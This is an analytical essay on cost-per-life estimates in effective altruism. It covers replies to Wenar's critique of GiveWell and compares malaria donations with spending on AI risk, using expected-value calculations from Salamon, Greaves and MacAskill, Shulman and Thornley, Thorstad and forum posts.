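Only a large harm would change the figure much. If a programme caused one death for every ten it averted, a cost of $5,000 per life would rise to about $5,600. GiveWell directed $21.7 million to New Incentives in 2025, enough to save about 4,800 lives at the charity's recent average, so the two killings would barely affect the estimate. Wenar can fairly reply that nobody has independently investigated how often such attacks happen. The political effects of aid are also much harder to put a limit on than the number of people killed in robberies.

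The economist John Quiggin, in *Wenar on why you shouldn’t try to help poor people* (2024), reads Wenar's article as claiming that aid generally does more harm than good, which would apply equally to government aid and long-established charities. Wenar rejects the view that aid doesn't work, and compares giving to prescribing a drug with known side effects. But a doctor needs to know how common and how serious the side effects are, and Wenar mostly lists possible ones. The philosopher Richard Y. Chappell objects that Wenar asks readers to picture the people aid might hurt but not the children who will die without it. In *A trilogy on anti-philanthropic misdirection* (2024), Chappell argues that public critics should give their readers an accurate sense of what matters most. Other philosophers have been more sympathetic to Wenar. Richard Pettigrew, as summarised by Longterm Wiki, agrees that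 charity evaluators should be more open about harms and include them in their calculations.

Wenar's other objection is that donors don't deserve all the credit. If a donor pays for a net and a child in Malawi survives, the mother who chose to use it also made a difference, as did the people who invented it. Wenar therefore thinks it is more accurate to say the donor gave the mother a chance to save her child.

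Wenar followed the article with an *Open Letter to Young EAs* (2024), and one reader answered the point about credit with the example of the Heimlich manoeuvre. Someone who uses it on a choking stranger saves a life, and in the same sense Henry Heimlich and the instructor who taught it saved that life too. Each of them was needed, even though only one person was saved. Another reader pointed out that the philosopher Derek Parfit had criticised the "share of the total" view, on which people must divide the credit between them. A donor deciding what to do needs to know how many more people will live if they give, and dividing that number by everyone who helped would obscure it.

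The same example shows why such claims shouldn't be added together. If the instructor and the rescuer each report a life saved, the total is two, although only one person was saved. Another participant in the discussion defended Wenar on roughly these grounds, arguing that effective altruists may exaggerate their impact when many people contribute to a result. A donor who pays for a net and a funder who pays for its delivery may both be essential to saving a child, but a combined total should count that child only once.

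Wenar also complains that GiveWell gives precise figures on its prominent pages but calls the same figures "extremely rough" on pages further down. That is a reasonable criticism of the presentation, and the misreadings above show that readers often miss the caveats. Wenar thinks GiveWell's founders knew too little about aid when they started. GiveWell has since found a related weakness in its own work. Its *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* lists a failure to engage with outside experts, and reports that staff spent 240 days at conferences and on site visits in 2024, up from 60 the year before.

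### Giving without the figure

GiveWell had already argued in 2013 that its estimate was a poor basis for the moral argument. In *The moral case for giving doesn’t rely on questionable quantitative estimates*, Karnofsky wrote that Singer and others weaken their case by relying on a price per life, because critics can attack the price and avoid the question of how much to give. Karnofsky preferred to start from global inequality, which hardly anyone disputes. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people, estimated that its recipients lived on about 65 cents a day. A $1,000 donation would put about $900 in their hands, enough to roughly double what a family of four consumes in a year, whether or not it saves a life.

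Jonah Sinick, who had left GiveWell by then, thought this gave up too much. He found the pond argument persuasive because the child gains so much and the rescuer loses so little, but saving a life really cost at least ten times what Singer had first suggested. Helping a family replace a thatched roof with an iron one is a good use of money, but less compelling than saving a drowning child. Another reader, Vipul Naik, said he wanted to give less as GiveWell's estimates rose. A third calculated that earning the $2,300 AMF then needed to save a life would take 343 hours at the federal minimum wage, or about two months of full-time work. At the same wage, earning today's $5,500 would take about five months.

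Karnofsky replied that these readers wanted more precision than anyone could reasonably expect. He said GiveWell couldn't be precise enough for someone who would give a different amount if the estimate changed by a factor of five or ten. Its estimate for AMF has risen by a factor of about 2.4 since then.

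## Estimates of lives saved per dollar spent on AI risk

Some effective altruists think that donors could save more lives by working on AI risk than by buying nets. Their worry is that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and cause human extinction or some other permanent disaster. Nobody can count the deaths this work has averted, because no such disaster has happened. The usual method is to estimate how far the money lowers the probability of a catastrophe, then multiply by the number of lives a catastrophe would cost:

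cost per expected life = money spent ÷ (reduction in probability × lives at stake)

If a flood would kill 10,000 people, and $1 million of flood defences cuts the chance of it from 3% to 2%, the defences save 100 lives in expectation, at a cost of $10,000 each.

### The break-even point

At $5,000 per life, malaria charities would save 100,000 lives with $500 million, if they could spend that much without their costs rising. About 8 billion people are alive today, so spending the same amount on AI risk would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the probability of extinction by 100,000 divided by 8 billion, which is 0.00125 percentage points, or one in 80,000. By the same arithmetic, lowering the probability by a full percentage point would save more lives per dollar than malaria charities if it cost less than $400 billion.

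The exact malaria figure makes little difference to the comparison. The donor would need to reduce the risk by about 0.0018 percentage points at $3,500 per life and about 0.0011 at $5,500, which differ by a factor of 1.6. Published guesses at the cost of reducing the risk by one percentage point differ by a factor of nearly 40, and estimates of the number of lives at stake differ by far more.

### Eight lives per dollar

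In a 2009 talk, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), an early AI-risk charity, estimated that $100 of funding saves about 800 lives, or one life per 12.5 cents. That is 40,000 times as many lives per dollar as at $5,000 per life. At that rate, less than $1 billion would have saved as many people as were then alive, so the estimate could hold only for the first money spent, unless it also counted people not yet born.

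A critic later quoted the figure as "8 lives saved per dollar" donated to the institute, which gave the number correctly but left out how tentative it was. Defenders objected that Salamon had been valuing work on the whole problem, not donations to one charity, and had told the audience not to trust the calculation too much. But Salamon had also said that the bargain seemed robust. In a comment on a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011), a reader who had checked the recording noted that a slide emphasised the figure, so it wasn't a casual aside. Salamon has since said that the issue looks more complicated, that the true value is lower but still high, and that no particular calculation is robust.

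Holden Karnofsky had been hearing similar arguments at GiveWell. In the discussion under GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he agreed that AI carried enormous risks but did not think the institute was a good place to donate. He wrote that he would pay to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the numbers, but he had no idea how likely the institute was to succeed, beyond thinking it very unlikely. He compared this to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward for a small payment, and the victim pays because nobody can prove that the chance of receiving it is small enough to ignore. He also thought that projects with visible short-term results were easier to hold to account.

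Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who took part in the discussion, replied that people can be unsure of a probability and still be confident that it exceeds some minimum. A single vote in a swing state has perhaps a one-in-10-million chance of deciding a presidential election, and voting is still reasonable. Beckstead thought that a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly lower existential risk by one in a billion, and he offered this as a threshold for taking the cause seriously. In a world of 8 billion people, that reduction would save 8 lives on average, fewer than the 40 or so that someone would save by giving a tenth of a $50,000 salary to malaria charities for 40 years.

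In 2011 Karnofsky argued more generally that an estimate with weak support should move a donor only a little from their prior, which is what they believed before seeing it. Suppose a donor thinks that a good $5,000 donation saves one life, give or take one. Salamon's rate implies that it saves 40,000. If the margin of error on that estimate is as large as the estimate itself, and both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the donor should weight each number by the inverse of its squared error. The result is 1.00003 lives, so the estimate barely changes the donor's view. A much lower estimate of two lives, give or take two, would change it more, to 1.2.

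The result depends heavily on the bell curve, which treats very large effects as practically impossible. A donor might instead believe that charities differ by orders of magnitude. If the donor's own guess could easily be wrong by a factor of 10, and Salamon's by a factor of 1,000, the combined estimate is about 3 lives. That is a huge reduction from 40,000 but still better than nets. (The optimizer's curse is a closely related problem.)

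### Estimates that count future people

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a draft from September 2019, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill argued that the long-run future is the most important moral consideration. They imagined a donor with $10,000 who wants to do as much good as possible. They supposed that $1 billion of well-targeted grants could cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, with each dollar contributing equally. They also assumed a quadrillion future people, which would follow from a 1% chance that civilisation lasts another billion years at 10 billion people a century. On these assumptions, the donor's $10,000 would do as much good as saving 100,000 lives. At GiveWell's 2019 figure of $3,500 per life, the same money given to AMF would save about three.

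Greaves and MacAskill (2021) gave reasons for the figure of 0.001 percentage points. In surveys, experts tended to put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% to 10%. Greaves and MacAskill took 0.1% as a very cautious figure and judged that $1 billion would remove at least 1% of that risk. They admitted that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" behind such estimates.

Greaves and MacAskill raised their main estimate of the future population to 10²⁴ beings, because even a small chance that people or conscious machines settle the galaxy dominates the average. The estimated number of lives saved per $100 spent on AI risk therefore rose from 1,000 in the draft to a trillion, although the assumed effect on the risk was the same. The estimated cost of saving a life with nets rose only from $3,500 to $4,000. For readers who distrust assumptions about space settlement, they also gave a restricted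 estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, all on Earth. On that estimate, each $100 spent on AI risk saves 100 lives, compared with 0.025 for nets.

Almost all the lives counted in these results are those of people who don't exist yet. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, spending $1 billion to cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points costs $12,500 per life saved, which is worse than any of GiveWell's top charities. The 0.001 points was meant as a lower bound, so AI safety could still be a good buy for people now alive, but a donor who cares only about them would need a more optimistic estimate to choose it over those charities.

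### Estimates that count only people alive today

One such estimate comes from a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. A participant considered spending $500 million, which would roughly have doubled what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety, and multiplied four guesses:

- an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, within our lifetime
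- a 5% chance that AGI leads to an existential catastrophe
- a 10% chance that such a catastrophe kills everyone
- 1% of the problem solved by the money.

The participant concluded that AI safety was 4 times as good as GiveWell's charities, but the inputs give 3.2 times. Multiplied together, they come to 0.004 percentage points, or 320,000 lives, at about $1,600 per life. The difference hardly matters, given how uncertain the inputs are. If a catastrophe had a 50% chance of killing everyone, AI safety would be 16 times as good. If the money solved 0.1% of the problem, bed nets would be three times as good as AI safety.

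Another calculation favours spending on malaria. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* argues that existential risk can be a top priority without any appeal to the far future. A commenter, apparently the philosopher Elliott Thornley, disagreed. His more optimistic calculation with Carl Shulman implied that it would cost about $9,000 to save one person alive today, and the same money would save about two people from malaria.

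The figure seems to come from Shulman and Thornley (2024), *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, which proposes a $400 billion programme over a decade. They thought the programme would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and called 0.5 a better estimate. Dividing $400 billion by 0.5% of 9 billion people gives $8,900 per life. This is a poor guide to the cost of saving lives through AI safety, because the programme also covers nuclear war and pandemics, and at most $10 billion of the money is for AI. The calculation also assumes that a catastrophe kills everyone, but Shulman and Thornley define one as killing at least 5 billion people. With 5 billion deaths, the cost is $16,000 per life.

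Their test was whether the US government should pay for the programme, not whether it costs less per life saved than bed nets. American agencies value a life at $7 million or more. Even with the 0.1-point reduction, and counting only American lives, the programme costs about $2.2 million per life saved, so it passes easily.

Another commenter thought the $9,000 was clearly wrong, arguing that if it took a new Manhattan Project, at $26 billion in today's money, to reduce the risk by one percentage point, each life saved would cost $325. Someone else didn't take the $9,000 seriously either, because the risk reduction behind it seemed "pretty vibes-based". The reply, apparently Thornley's, was that any such calculation has to be a little like this, because there is little evidence on how much an intervention reduces the risk. An earlier forum post had reached a similar figure to the first commenter's,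 $375, by assuming that $100 million a year for 30 years would remove a hundredth of a 10% risk.

| Estimate | Money and assumed reduction | Price of one percentage point | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project comparison | $26 billion for 1 point | $26 billion | $325 |
| Earlier forum post | $3 billion for 0.1 points | $30 billion | $375 |
| Forum calculation with four guesses | $500 million for 0.004 points | $125 billion | $1,600 |
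| Break-even with malaria at $5,000 | – | $400 billion | $5,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, all catastrophes | $400 billion for 0.5 points | $800 billion | $8,900 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, present people only | $1 billion for 0.001 points | $1 trillion | $12,500 |

Some of the disagreement may come from different assumptions about how much has already been spent. The first percentage point of risk reduction could be cheap and the next several times more expensive, as with the marginal cost of nets. All six rows also count lives equally, regardless of how many years each person has left. Nets mostly save young children, who may gain almost 60 years, while the average person alive today has perhaps 40 left. Adjusting for this would improve the comparison for nets by about 50%, which could reverse only the closest results.

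### Short timelines and the value of a malaria donation

In 2026 a first-year university student posted a calculator on the Effective Altruism Forum that compares a career in AI safety with giving to GiveWell. With its default settings, adding one researcher does as much good as donating about $5.1 million a year. The calculator counts 90 billion present and future people. Counting only the 8 billion now alive would reduce the result to roughly $450,000 a year.

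One of its inputs was badly wrong. The student had attributed a 0.75% probability of AI catastrophe to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, but in May a member pointed out that the group's actual estimate, from 2022, was 25%. The student had used an AI model to find sources and could no longer say where the number came from. The error weakened the case for AI safety by a factor of about 33 compared with using Samotsvety's forecast. The wrong probability was plausible enough to publish, whereas anyone who checked would notice an error that large in GiveWell's figures for the price of nets or child mortality.

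The calculator also discounts malaria donations for the chance that AGI arrives soon. It starts from $4,000 per life and considers three cases for the period before about 2033. If AGI arrives and goes well (28.5%), AI soon ends malaria, and the donation keeps 10% of its value because the child "would have been saved anyway". If AI causes a catastrophe (0.2%), the child lives about two more years instead of 58, and the donation keeps about 3% of its value. Otherwise (71.3%), it keeps its full value. The weighted average is 74%, which raises the cost per life to $5,400.

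Nearly all of this discount comes from the first case, and the reasoning there is mistaken for a donation made now. A child whom a net saves in 2027 would otherwise have died that year, so an AI that eradicates malaria in 2033 would come too late to save them. The AI might even lengthen the life that the net saved. The argument works for nets that people would still be using after malaria had disappeared, but a net lasts only about two years. Correcting this mistake reduces the discount from 26% to 0.2%.

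The possibility of an AI catastrophe is a reason to discount the value of malaria donations. If the chance were 25%, all of it before 2033, a donation would lose about a quarter of its value and the effective cost per life saved would rise to about $5,300. The donation would avert the same number of deaths, but each would add fewer years of life on average. The effective cost would double only if a child saved today had roughly an even chance of dying in an AI catastrophe within a few years.

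### Whether the money reduces the risk at all

GiveWell's estimates also contain guesses, but the effect of nets on child deaths comes from trials, while the corresponding number for AI safety is a judgment. People sometimes lose sight of this when they copy figures from one another. For example, one forum post put the cost of reducing existential risk at $125 to $1,250 per present life, based on a proposal to pay $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01 percentage points of risk reduction. A commenter pointed out that the proposal set out what funders should be willing to pay and didn't show that anyone could achieve the reduction for that amount.

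Safety work could even raise the risk. In the 2010 discussion on GiveWell's blog, Ian Turner asked what would happen if a charity trying to reduce existential risk brought about the end of life instead. In a related exchange, another participant, Paul Crowley, said donors needn't be certain, so long as the work reduces the risk by some amount in expectation. That is correct, but the estimate is then very sensitive to the chance of harm. If safety work has a 90% chance of lowering the risk and a 10% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected benefit is a fifth lower than if it were certain to help, and the cost per life is a quarter higher. At 60% and 40%, the cost is five times as high, and at even odds the expected number of lives saved is zero.

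AI safety work could plausibly do harm. A commenter on the 2026 calculator argued that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Malaria programmes can do harm too, as Wenar stresses, but a programme that has cut deaths in randomised trials is unlikely to be raising them overall. AI safety work has no comparable test of whether it lowers or raises the risk.

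### Thorstad on the size of the future

Even if the money reduces the risk, far fewer future lives may be at stake than longtermists assume. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, but disputes how longtermists add them up.

One mistake is to treat a small cut in the total risk over all future time as a small achievement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that, if humanity could have a billion years ahead of it, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. But for humanity to have even a millionth of a percent chance of surviving that long, the risk in each century must be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, and people alive now have little control over the risk a million years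 from now.

A related mistake is to count the whole future as saved by preventing an AI catastrophe this century, even if something else is likely to end it soon afterwards. With a constant 20% risk per century, humanity can expect about five centuries, counting the one just saved (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on). At 10 billion people per century, that is 50 billion lives, far fewer than 10¹⁴. So people who think the world is very dangerous have less reason to expect an enormous benefit from removing one danger.

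Thorstad also objects that longtermists assume future populations will fill whatever space is available. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and if they settle at 1.66 children per woman, one projection puts all future births at only 20 to 30 billion.

Thorstad calculated costs for biosecurity, where the first two corrections raised one estimate from $18–$50 per year of life to $35,000–$100,000. The same reasoning can be applied to the restricted estimate for AI. If $1 billion reduces the risk by 0.001 percentage points and 10¹⁴ lives are at stake, saving a life costs $1. With 50 billion lives at stake it costs $2,000, and with 30 billion it costs about $3,300. AI safety is still cheaper per life than a malaria charity that saves a life for $5,000, but the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs.

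Longtermists can reply that the danger is temporary. If humanity gets through this century and the risk then drops to 0.01% per century, the expected future is about 10,000 centuries long and the cost per life returns to $1. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils hypothesis and mostly sets it aside in the paper. The hypothesis matters a great deal, because assuming a risk of 0.01% instead of 20% lowers the cost per life by a factor of 2,000.

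### Whether future people count as lives saved

Malaria kills children who already exist, whereas most of the people in the longtermist total would never exist if humanity went extinct. On "person-affecting" views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so the absence of these people may be no loss. Greaves and MacAskill accept that extinction may then be only modestly bad, or even neutral. They answer that donors can also improve the lives of whoever does exist, for instance by influencing the goals of a very powerful AI, and that most person-affecting views would value this.

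Greaves and MacAskill write that $10,000 is "equivalent", on a utilitarian view, to 100,000 lives saved. Shortening that to "saves 100,000 lives" repeats the confusion between a life and a life saved equivalent, on a much larger scale. The comparison is uneven because it counts the descendants of people saved from extinction but not those of children saved by nets. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they leave out the long-run effects of nets, and think nets are unlikely to be the best way to improve the far future.

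### How funders divide their money

A funder who believed that AI safety saved eight lives per dollar would stop buying nets until that advantage had disappeared. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of both causes and has not done this. Greaves and MacAskill reported that it was the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and that it was spending under $30 million a year on AI risk in 2020. It has since committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 alone. It has long divided its budget among different moral outlooks instead of giving everything to the cause with the highest estimate, a policy it calls worldview diversification.

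The comparison also depends on whether there are projects ready to fund. The Against Malaria Foundation can already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on nets. A forum post calculated that, assuming a 10% risk of extinction, delaying AGI by one day would be worth about $500 million at GiveWell's cost per life saved. A commenter replied that no organisation was ready to take $500 million and produce that delay.
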